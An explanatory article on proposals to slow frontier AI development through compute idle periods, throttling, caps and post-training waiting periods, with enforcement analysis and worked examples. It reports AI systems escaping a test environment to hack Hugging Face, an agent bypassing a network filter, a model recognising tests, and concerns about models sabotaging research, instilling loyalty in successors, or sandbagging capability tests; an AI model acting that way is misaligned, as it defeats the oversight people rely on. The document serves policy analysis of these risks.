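# Compulsory idle periods, throttling and compute caps for advanced AI: the proposals and how they could be enforced

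## Chips, computation and the ways a rule can limit them

Compulsory idle periods, throttling and compute caps are rules, most of them still proposals, that would slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence by limiting "compute", the computing power that developers use to build or run AI systems. An idle period requires specified machines to stop computing for a set time. A waiting period bars a developer, for some days or months, from using a newly trained model to develop more capable ones. Throttling slows chips or AI systems. A compute cap sets a maximum amount of computation, and an allocation floor reserves a minimum share of a company's computing power for a stated use, such as safety research.

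All of these are ways of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the advance of frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability reached so far) without stopping all work on them.

### Why people want to slow development

The word "pacing" spread with the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), which 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed in its first days. The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control, and that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) stresses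 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what the typical employee thinks, though it is good evidence of what many senior researchers fear.

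A week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been a leading advocate of developing AI quickly, but he afterwards said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

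The deeper worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, in its full form without human involvement. Rodriguez (2026) explains why this would intensify the race between companies. A developer that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind its rivals. But if a rival's AI can do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies running around the clock, the same pause could put the developer several months behind, and the gap would keep widening.

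How soon this could happen is uncertain. Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that models cannot yet build their successors on their own but could "in the near future". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, which reports his comments, also cites a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. By contrast, Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, note that an independent index of AI capabilities kept by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. They add that compute shortages or diminishing returns to research might hold progress to its current rate even as machines take over more of the work. METR's figure is newer but covers only one company.

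Pacing is a weaker demand than a pause. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's (quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time for a deal with China (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

One objection to all of this is that delay does harm. Even Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, grants that not building AI deprives people of its benefits, and he believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year's delay would mean deaths that AI could have prevented. Rodriguez replies that a slowdown would leave today's models in use, with most of their value still untapped, and Fist and Khan reply that staff and chips taken off automated research could go into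 spreading AI through the economy. These replies hold for benefits that existing models can deliver, but not for cures that depend on models nobody has built yet.

Other opponents worry more about power than about lost benefits. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who regards "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger. It also reports that Donald Trump emphasizes winning the race against China.

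### What the chips do

Modern AI runs on specialised chips. Most descend from graphics processing units, which engineers first designed to draw images. Researchers began using these units to train AI systems around 2010 to 2012. Developers now link thousands of chips by fast networks into a cluster, usually inside one data centre. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard account of why this hardware matters to governments, and most of what follows on chips comes from it.

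An AI model consists largely of parameters, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a training run, chips process a vast amount of data and adjust the parameters until the model performs well. Developers then refine the model, for instance by training it further on human feedback, which typically takes far less compute than the main run. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answers. Each answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but models produce a great many of them. Google put inference at 60% of the energy it used for machine learning in 2019 to 2021, and Amazon's cloud business put it at 90% of its own workload. Those figures are old and the balance may have shifted, but they show why a rule that slowed every chip equally would affect ordinary users as well as the people building the next model.

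The remaining use of compute is research experiments. Before a company commits months of computation to a new method, its researchers test the idea in smaller runs, and more compute lets them test more ideas. This is relevant to the worry about self-improvement because an AI system that does research uses compute both for inference, while it reasons and writes code, and for running the experiments it devises. Limits on chips would therefore affect automated research as well as large training runs.

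### Why chips are easier to regulate than data or algorithms

An AI model has three technical inputs: data, algorithms (the methods by which it learns) and compute. Sastry and colleagues rate these and human talent on four properties that would help a regulator. Compute is the only input that scores high on any of them, and it scores high on all four.

- **Detection.** A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts networking, storage and cooling. A site like that needs permits, a large power supply and a building that satellites can usually see.
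- **Exclusion.** Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it, and while one user occupies it nobody else can use the same capacity. A published algorithm, by contrast, spreads at almost no cost. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict a new encryption method, RSA, and failed.
- **Measurement.** An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and network bandwidth. No comparable unit exists for the skill of a research team.
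- **Few suppliers.** At the time of the paper one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips.

An inspector can find a data centre without knowing what its chips are computing, and most large data centres also do work unrelated to AI. To tell a training run from a weather forecast, the inspector needs information from inside the building, which puts privacy and trade secrets at risk.

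Once a model exists, a copy of it can run on relatively little hardware, and thieves can steal the file that holds its parameters. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of models cannot be enough for the gravest risks, and that governments also need some control over development, where the computation is large and concentrated. They say this control would make several measures possible, including a slower overall pace and compute caps. The paper's nineteen authors disagree about which of these would be desirable.

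### The arithmetic of a training run

The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures speed, and FLOP alone measures an amount of work done. They relate as kilometres per hour relate to kilometres. For any run:

total computation (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of each chip (FLOP/s) × share of peak achieved × time (seconds)

The third factor accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data from memory or from one another, which keeps them from ever sustaining the maker's quoted speed.

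A hypothetical training run uses 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s (a million billion operations per second) and achieving 40% of that peak. Together they perform 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations per second. They need 10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP.

An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models already includes a hardware-based approach to estimating training compute.

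Historically, much of the growth in AI compute has come from using more chips. From 2010 on, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, while the computation a given sum of money buys took two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference by spending more and building larger clusters.

The formula gives an amount of computation, but people worry about capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's errors on its training task shrink steadily as compute, data and model size grow. These laws less reliably predict particular skills, some of which have appeared suddenly. They also hold only for a given method. When researchers improve algorithmic efficiency, the same capability takes less compute, which is a weakness of every rule that works through the formula. Rodriguez compares a compute limit to rationing a car's fuel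 while engineers are free to build a better engine.

### Where each rule acts

The rules differ in the part of the relation they touch. The examples below apply each of them to the illustrative run.

| Rule | What it limits | Effect on the 145-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Idle period | Time in which the chips may work | Idle half the time: 289 days |
| Waiting period | Time before the new model may help develop others | Run unchanged; the wait begins when it ends |
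| Throttling | Speed of each chip | Half speed: 289 days |
| Compute cap | Total computation, or number of chips | Total capped at 10^25 FLOP: the run must stop after about 14 days |
| Allocation floor | Chips left over for other uses | Half the chips reserved for another use: 289 days |

Three of the rows show the same 289 days because the factors multiply, so halving any one of them doubles the time. A developer can therefore undo such a rule by increasing a factor that the rule doesn't limit. If chips must sit idle half the time, a developer with 20,000 chips can buy 20,000 more and finish in 145 days, the same time as without the rule. Doubling the number of chips also cancels half-speed throttling and the allocation floor, since half of 40,000 chips is 20,000. It doesn't get around a cap on total computation, because extra chips only make the developer reach the cap sooner. A cap on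 the number of chips prevents the purchase, but the developer can still run its existing chips for longer.

A waiting period lengthens the interval between one generation of models and the next, though the chips can run at full speed throughout. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of this kind for its own models in November 2026.

A cap also differs from a compute threshold, though legal texts express both as a number of FLOP. A cap forbids computation beyond that number, while a threshold attaches duties to crossing it and lets the work continue. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* explains that under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a model that crosses 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks, and the law presumes that the model carries systemic risk. The illustrative run would cross that threshold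 in its third week. Its developer would have to notify the office and meet the duties that follow from the presumption, but could train for another 130 days. A cap at the same number would end the run with a tenth of its planned computation done.

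## Compulsory idle periods for AI hardware

A rest cycle is an idle period that recurs on a schedule, such as one day in every seven. A rule requiring rest cycles would have to define several details that the word "rest" leaves unspecified.

The most important choice in designing an idle period is which work has to stop. If all work must stop, customers who depend on the chips lose service until the period ends. If only training must stop, the chips can keep answering users' questions, but someone has to determine what each chip is computing. If only one model must stop, its developer can use the same chips for another model, so total computation may not fall.

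The rule also needs a schedule. One idle day in seven gives a duty cycle (the share of time that a machine works) of six sevenths, or about 86%. The machines would have to stop together, because a developer could otherwise idle a different seventh of its chips each day and never interrupt a training run.

Rules for idle periods also have to settle whether a timer or an official restarts the machines. If a timer does it, work resumes regardless of what inspectors found. If an official has to approve the restart, that official can turn a one-day pause into an indefinite halt by withholding approval. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on how governments can halt AI systems already in operation, finds that existing provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect reopening. It contrasts them with a US government restriction on Anthropic's most advanced AI in 2026, after which access returned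 in stages that depended on evidence.

### Who has proposed it

Few people appear to have explicitly proposed scheduled rest for machines. *Feedback requested*, a draft manifesto on Hugging Face's discussion forum, is one exception. Its tenth article gives a "Continuous Cycle AI" a "Right to Rest", on the ground that "no enduring intelligence benefits from perpetual cognitive exertion". The article lists rest, maintenance, observation and passive monitoring as states such a system should have, though a machine that is observing and monitoring is still running. It sets no hours and doesn't say who would enforce them. The post is unreviewed, and it presents rest as good for an AI, not as a way to slow anything down. Apart from a preprint on entropy pulses with cooldowns, which belongs with the entropy-based limits covered later, there is little other support for literal rest periods.

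Idle hardware also appears in more developed work on pacing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from a forecasting group, lists "idle compute (or compute doing proof-of-work)" among the quantities that a pacing rule could act on. Proof-of-work is a calculation done only to show that the machine has done it, and a chip running it is unavailable for training. The group suggests no figure for idle compute and doesn't include it among its four main options. However, its strictest option requires all compute to serve outside customers, which would leave any surplus idle.

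### Whether rest gives people time to inspect

The case for compulsory idle periods assumes that they give people time to inspect the machines' work, that they slow progress, and that outsiders can tell whether the machines have stopped.

A regular halt would give reviewers time to catch up, since people read logs and hold meetings at human speed while AI agents can work through the night and the weekend. But reviewers have to run a model to test it, so a rule that stops all work would also stop the tests. If the rule exempted tests, regulators would again have to work out what the chips are doing. Developers also save copies of a model during training, and reviewers can examine a saved copy while the run continues. A halt would still keep the developer from moving on before the reviewers finish.

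A fixed schedule is also poorly suited to the moments when inspection matters most. The AI Futures Project considers a developer that catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to the current one. The group writes that slowing down would probably help, but that the developer would do better to withdraw the misaligned model and wait until good safeguards are in place. A weekly day off starts and ends on a set schedule, but this pause would have to start when the developer discovers the problem and last until it is fixed.

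### How much a day off in seven slows progress

The illustrative training run of the previous section takes 145 days on 20,000 chips. With one idle day in seven:

calendar time = working time ÷ duty cycle = 145 ÷ (6/7) ≈ 169 days

The run finishes 24 days late. Throttling the chips to six sevenths of their speed would have the same effect.

The effect on the whole field is smaller than it looks, because methods improve while the chips stand idle. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a round figure for the sake of the example. A developer who loses a seventh of its computation is back where it would have been once its methods are 7/6 as efficient, which takes:

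ln(7/6) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 0.14 years, or about 1.7 months

From then on it reaches each level of capability about 1.7 months late. The delay stays constant because the rule doesn't change the rate of improvement. If developers also keep doubling the compute in their largest runs every six months, as they did for years after 2010, the delay shrinks to about three weeks.

This calculation assumes that methods improve as fast under the rule as without it. They might improve more slowly, because researchers can't run as many experiments when chips sit idle. If methods advanced only while chips were running, the field would fall another 52 days behind for every year the rule lasted. The AI Futures Project gives a reason to doubt this extreme case, at least for now. It expects people to keep finding ways to run models more efficiently even if companies could do no frontier training. But as AI systems do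 more of the research, the field gets closer to that extreme, because a stop on all work would also stop the AI systems doing the research.

Even then, the rule might add little time when time is most valuable. If AI systems compressed a year of progress into a month, one idle day in seven would lengthen that month by about five days. The AI Futures Project raises the same objection to rules that hold research to a constant percentage of compute, because most of the extra time comes while capabilities are still relatively low, and the group cares most about slowing down later.

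As under the half-time rule in the previous section, the developer can make up the lost time by buying more chips. Here it needs only one sixth more, about 23,300 in all, to still finish in 145 days. If the government later lifts the rule, the larger cluster can run all week and finish the same run in 124 days, faster than if the rule had never existed.

The AI Futures Project sees this danger on a larger scale in international agreements, which could leave a great deal of compute not being used to advance AI. It calls this compute "dry tinder" because developers could turn all of it to advancing AI at once if the agreement collapsed. A rest cycle therefore also needs a limit on the number of chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) surveys plans for stopping AI development, including one that would pause the production of new AI chips worldwide, though a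 government able to enforce that pause would have little need for a weekly rest day.

### Whether outsiders can see it

A full shutdown looks easy to check from outside, since a large data centre that stops working draws far less electricity.

Grid data is unreliable evidence that chips are idle, however. Nieboer (2026) reports in *Load at Play* that a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia in July 2026 led data centres there to move more than 3 gigawatts of demand to backup generators within seconds. To the grid operator, that demand seemed to vanish, although backup power is meant to keep the machines running. Nieboer also suspects that some large users in Texas switched to batteries and on-site generation that month to reduce their transmission charges, which depend on how much power they draw at peak times. An inspector who monitored only the grid connection would have counted all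 of these users as idle. Proof-of-work creates the opposite problem, because the chips draw power as if they were training. Proving that chips are idle therefore requires evidence from inside the site, which the section on inspection covers.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that slowing AI development requires largely the same monitoring infrastructure as halting it. If so, a government that wanted AI hardware to sit idle one day in seven would have to build most of the infrastructure needed for a complete halt, but would delay development by a few weeks.

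Idling hardware makes more sense as an emergency measure. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could today control how fast its own companies develop AI with almost no preparation, by relying on auditors with extensive access, whistleblowers and heavy penalties. Rival states would need longer to set up checks they both trusted. If they had to pause without preparing, the group writes, each might have to shut down the large majority of its graphics processing units for a time. With preparation, they could instead modify the hardware so that it only serves existing models, and users would keep their service. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes a scenario, "Last-minute Wake-up", in which the world would face an unprepared pause because leaders take no substantial steps until AI is very advanced and has already done serious harm.

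### The nearest rule in force: Texas

Texas already makes data centres give up grid power in an emergency. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which took effect in June 2025, covers very large electricity users on the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). It combines compulsory cuts with a voluntary programme, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. The Public Utility Commission of Texas has since added conditions for sites that share a connection with a power plant.

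| Arrangement | Which sites | Trigger | What the site must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load shedding | Customers at transmission voltage connected after 31 December 2025, except critical industrial and gas facilities; no minimum size | "Firm load shed", when utilities cut customers off to protect the grid | Accept a cut, through equipment installed before connection where the utility needs it |
| Backup order | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts with backup for at least half their demand | A grid emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy | Run on backup generators or reduce demand |
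| Voluntary reductions | Sites of at least 75 megawatts that win a contract | An expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | Stay curtailed until the emergency ends or power can safely return |
| Shared connections | New sites of at least 75 megawatts that share a connection with an existing power plant | An ERCOT instruction in an emergency | Curtail fully within 30 minutes, without compensation |

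The 75-megawatt threshold is high for a rule about AI, because a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, which would draw somewhat over 25 megawatts, could fall well below it. Only the load-shedding provision would be likely to apply to such a cluster, and only if the cluster took its power at transmission voltage.

The commission decided its first case on a shared connection in July 2026. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes a planned 260-megawatt AI data centre, a project with Google, that would share a connection with a 265.5-megawatt wind farm. Another data centre behind the same wind farm already had to shed 265.5 megawatts on command. The companies objected that the two obligations together came to twice the wind farm's capacity. The commission replied that if only one data centre stopped, the other would absorb the wind power and none of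 it would reach the grid. Idle rules that cover only some AI clusters have the same weakness, because a developer can move work from a covered cluster to an exempt one.

The developer also argued that shutting down within 30 minutes would damage servers and could lose data. The commission held that the grid's needs come first, and treated the damage as a commercial risk that the company had accepted in return for a faster connection. It did tell ERCOT to give an hour's notice "when practicable". The order shows that a regulator can compel an AI data centre to disconnect at short notice and at its owner's expense. It is weaker evidence of how much frequent shutdowns would harm the hardware, because the commission was deciding who should bear that risk and had no record of weekly stops to consider.

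Texas has partly settled who decides when a site can restart. Under separate rules for how large sites respond to voltage dips, ERCOT, the state's grid operator, can disconnect a site that poses an imminent risk and keep it off until the owner demonstrates compliance to ERCOT's satisfaction, according to an engineering firm quoted by Utility Dive. An AI regulator with the power to approve restarts would need a similar test, but whether it is safe to resume training is much harder to measure than how a site responds to a voltage dip.

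The Texas rules work partly because companies want a grid connection and accept conditions to get one. They also apply only in emergencies, and ERCOT does not need to know what the chips are computing. Their purpose is to free electricity for other users, so a data centre that switches to its own generators under a backup order has complied, even if it keeps training a model. White & Case suggests that the 30-minute rule could encourage developers to build long-duration storage and sites with no grid connection. A government that relied on the power supply to enforce idle periods would give AI companies the same incentive, and it could not cut the power at sites that left the grid.

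## Waiting periods before a new model may help build the next

Among the developed proposals, a waiting period is the closest to a rest cycle, though it restricts the newest model rather than the chips. Unlike a period of idle hardware, the wait starts when a developer finishes a model, which is when reviewers most need time to examine it, and it leaves the chips available for their tests. But inspectors cannot check compliance by measuring electricity use, because the rule changes only what one model may work on.

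### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

The best-known version is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an outline of US legislation published on 30 November. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end are routine jobs, such as writing code to filter data, for which AI companies have used models for years. At the other is full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to reach. He proposes the waiting period as a way to draw a line between the two. Under the proposal, as quoted by Lifland, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the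 wait substantially. Safety work could continue, since the ban covers only this use of the model.

He compares the wait to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Control rods absorb neutrons in a nuclear reactor, which lets operators hold a chain reaction at a steady rate. The comparison is loose, because operators adjust the rods as their instrument readings change, while a fixed wait stays the same however fast research moves. The agency's power to extend the wait is the part of the proposal most like a control rod.

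Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period for itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary from Tech Trenches, reports that alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), security and other safety work are exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and has said that Anthropic may lengthen it. He argues that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately working on its successor.

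### The nine-month rule

The AI Futures Project has proposed a much stricter limit, under which only models that finished training at least about nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. The group offers the nine-month figure as a best guess. A developer that finished a model every 120 days would complete two more before it could use the first for AI research.

The group gives several reasons for the rule besides the delay. A model would have to wait longer for a chance to sabotage AI research or make its successor loyal to itself. The public would also probably use a new model before its developer's own researchers could, giving society more time to respond. Anthropic's current practice could reverse that order. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier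 models, and its own researchers need to wait only 14 days. However, Anthropic has also put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

A rule based on a model's age requires only a date to apply, but age is a rough guide to capability. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore describes a variant that lets researchers use any model no more capable than those the company had some months ago. It also describes a freeze, which bars every model above a fixed level of capability from AI research. A freeze would become more restrictive as frontier models improved, because the permitted level wouldn't rise with them.

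The AI Futures Project predicts that the nine-month rule would allow faster progress than allocation floors at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones, which suits the group's preference for slowing down late. It still considers a well-run system of risk assessment better than either, because assessors could slow a company down at the moments of greatest danger. elifland and romeo rate waiting periods about equal to caps on research compute, or slightly worse, and would ideally combine them. The cap would slow research immediately, and the wait would have more effect later.

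### How much a wait slows the cycle

Suppose a developer takes 120 days to get from one generation of models to the next. If no useful work could happen during the wait, the cycle would lengthen by the full wait. In practice, people and older models continue doing research, so the delay is shorter. The last column of the table assumes that research with the older model goes two thirds as fast as it would with the new one.

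| Wait | Longest possible cycle | Cycle if research continues at two thirds speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 134 days (12% longer) | 125 days (4% longer) |
| 60 days | 180 days (50% longer) | 140 days (17% longer) |
| 90 days | 210 days (75% longer) | 150 days (25% longer) |

The last column comes from:

delay per generation = wait × (1 − research speed with the older model ÷ research speed with the new one)

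When a new model is only slightly better than the last, the fraction is close to one and the wait causes almost no delay. If a new model could do research on its own and the old one could not, the fraction would fall towards zero and the developer would lose nearly all of the waiting time. The rule therefore slows development most when self-improvement is strongest. One idle day in seven takes up the same share of time whether progress is fast or slow, but a 60-day wait could triple the length of a generation that would otherwise take 30 days. The AI Futures Project hopes that this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, because if they are right, the rule will slow development very little.

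Delays also accumulate over generations because each late model starts helping to build its successor later, so the total delay can exceed a single wait. Gould and Bostock ran the AI Futures Project's mathematical model of AI progress and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. They attribute the modest delay to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

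Lifland, who used the same model, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumption that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model. Lifland's agreement with Gould and Bostock is weak confirmation, since they all relied on the same assumptions about how AI speeds up research.

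In his September essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would add much less time than that. In their results, each day of a 60-day wait produces about 2.1 days of delay. If that ratio held for longer waits, delaying superintelligence by a year would take a wait of about 174 days. The ratio was higher, at 2.6, for the 14-day wait, so it may keep falling as waits grow, and a year's delay would then take an even longer wait. Achieving that delay would depend largely on the agency using its discretion to extend the period.

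### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

A waiting period is useful only if new models speed up the building of their successors. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

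METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

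METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but regards that share as very uncertain. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions are still less important.

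In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor. A large rise in code also does not mean an equal rise in progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code each quarter as the 2021–2025 average. If writing code had been half of the work and became instantaneous, research would at most double in speed, unless people also found ways to replace the other half with code. One suggestion in the discussion of an analysis by Kwa is that teams now test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

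Several things weaken METR's estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's possible explanations for this gap are that Anthropic's older scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The finding also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the results from public models alone are also consistent with a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

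Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that the details could help other developers move faster. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them as the right choice. METR could disclose the redactions and how far its findings depended on the redacted material, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the case.

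The present speed-up doesn't settle whether the loop will run away. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but has little confidence in that conclusion. In ronbodkin's model in *AI Takeoff* (2026), progress depends partly on judging whether a result that looks good in tests is valuable in the real world. He assumes that AI will learn this judgement slowly because it is hard to measure, and the model then predicts AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work in February 2029. If AI learned this judgement as quickly as the AI Futures Project assumes it will learn research skills generally, the date would move to June 2027. Changing this one assumption moves the date by twenty months, and nobody has yet tested it well.

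The delay caused by a waiting period depends on how much faster research goes with the newest model than with the one before it. METR's headline figure doesn't isolate this difference, but it does allow a rough upper bound on the delay. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise in the rate of progress from 1 to 1.9, then without AI's contribution progress would run at about 1.2 times the old rate, or 62% of its present speed. If Anthropic lost all of those gains during a 60-day wait, it would be delayed by about 23 days per model generation. But it would lose only the gains from its newest model, so at present the delay is probably shorter.

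The main argument for adopting a wait now is therefore that it would help prepare for faster self-improvement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as practice.

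### What counts as a new model, and as capability research

Amodei's wording covers a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could avoid the wait by advancing in steps too small to qualify. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August to September and a third in September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. If each counted as new, a 90-day wait would keep Anthropic's researchers about two versions behind. If a regulator treated the later two as updates of the July model, the researchers could use them without waiting. The regulator could prevent this by comparing every version with the last one that had completed a wait, so that small improvements would eventually add up to a significant one.

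The regulator would then need a reliable measure of capability, and a developer might train its models to underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training a model further on AI research tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears. Auditors could also have other AI systems search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

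A copy of a model saved in the final weeks of training may be almost as good as the finished model, so if the waiting period starts only when training ends, researchers can use the unfinished copy before then. Restarting the wait after every change would discourage developers from correcting safety faults. A sensible rule would bar unfinished copies from capability research and allow small safety corrections without a new wait, but someone would have to judge which corrections were small.

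The hardest distinction to make is between safety and capability research. Training on human feedback began partly as a way to make models follow people's intentions, and it also made chatbots far more useful. A model that can find faults in monitoring software can also find them in training software. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complex or too easy to evade. It suggests that companies could instead do their safety research on a reserved share of their compute and publish the results, so that any gain in capability would reach their competitors too.

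An auditor would need records of what each model had worked on. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the purpose, user and model for every computing job. An auditor could search such a log for research jobs that used a model still in its waiting period, then examine those the company had labelled as safety work.

If a wait applied only inside the company, and the developer sold the new model to the public in the meantime, an outside firm could use the model to produce training data and sell the data back to the developer. Rivals could also use it for their own research while the developer had to wait. elifland and romeo distinguish these internal waits from "uniform" ones, which also apply to outside users. A uniform wait would prevent both uses, but the developer would have to monitor what its customers were doing.

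### Voluntary pauses and delays

Calls for AI developers to pause are older than these proposals. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop for at least six months training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. No leading developer announced such a pause, and no government imposed one.

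By June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause on the condition that several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, "agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). Sceptics suspected a business motive, since the company had confidentially filed to sell shares only days before, as Scientific American noted. A company that supports such a condition does not have to pause as long as a single rival refuses.

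After finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking, OpenAI held back its biggest training run for a few weeks that summer to improve security and run more tests, according to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the run restarted on 28 August. The company began releasing Astra six days later. Rodriguez reports that the testers had told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, partly because it recognised about half the time that it was in a test. The pause gave the testers time to examine the model, but did not oblige OpenAI to wait until they could tell whether it was safe.

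OpenAI announced another pause in September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and reached an outside chatbot. The pause covered training, testing and any use of its most capable models with access to tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported that the company shelved the October release of a newer version of Astra.

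Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks. By Amodei's account, the delay did not follow an incident. The company may wait longer if its safety and security work is not far enough along. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes how Anthropic is using the time. Dozens of engineers have moved from capability research to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than a hundred others are to follow. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, which makes the models harder to steal.

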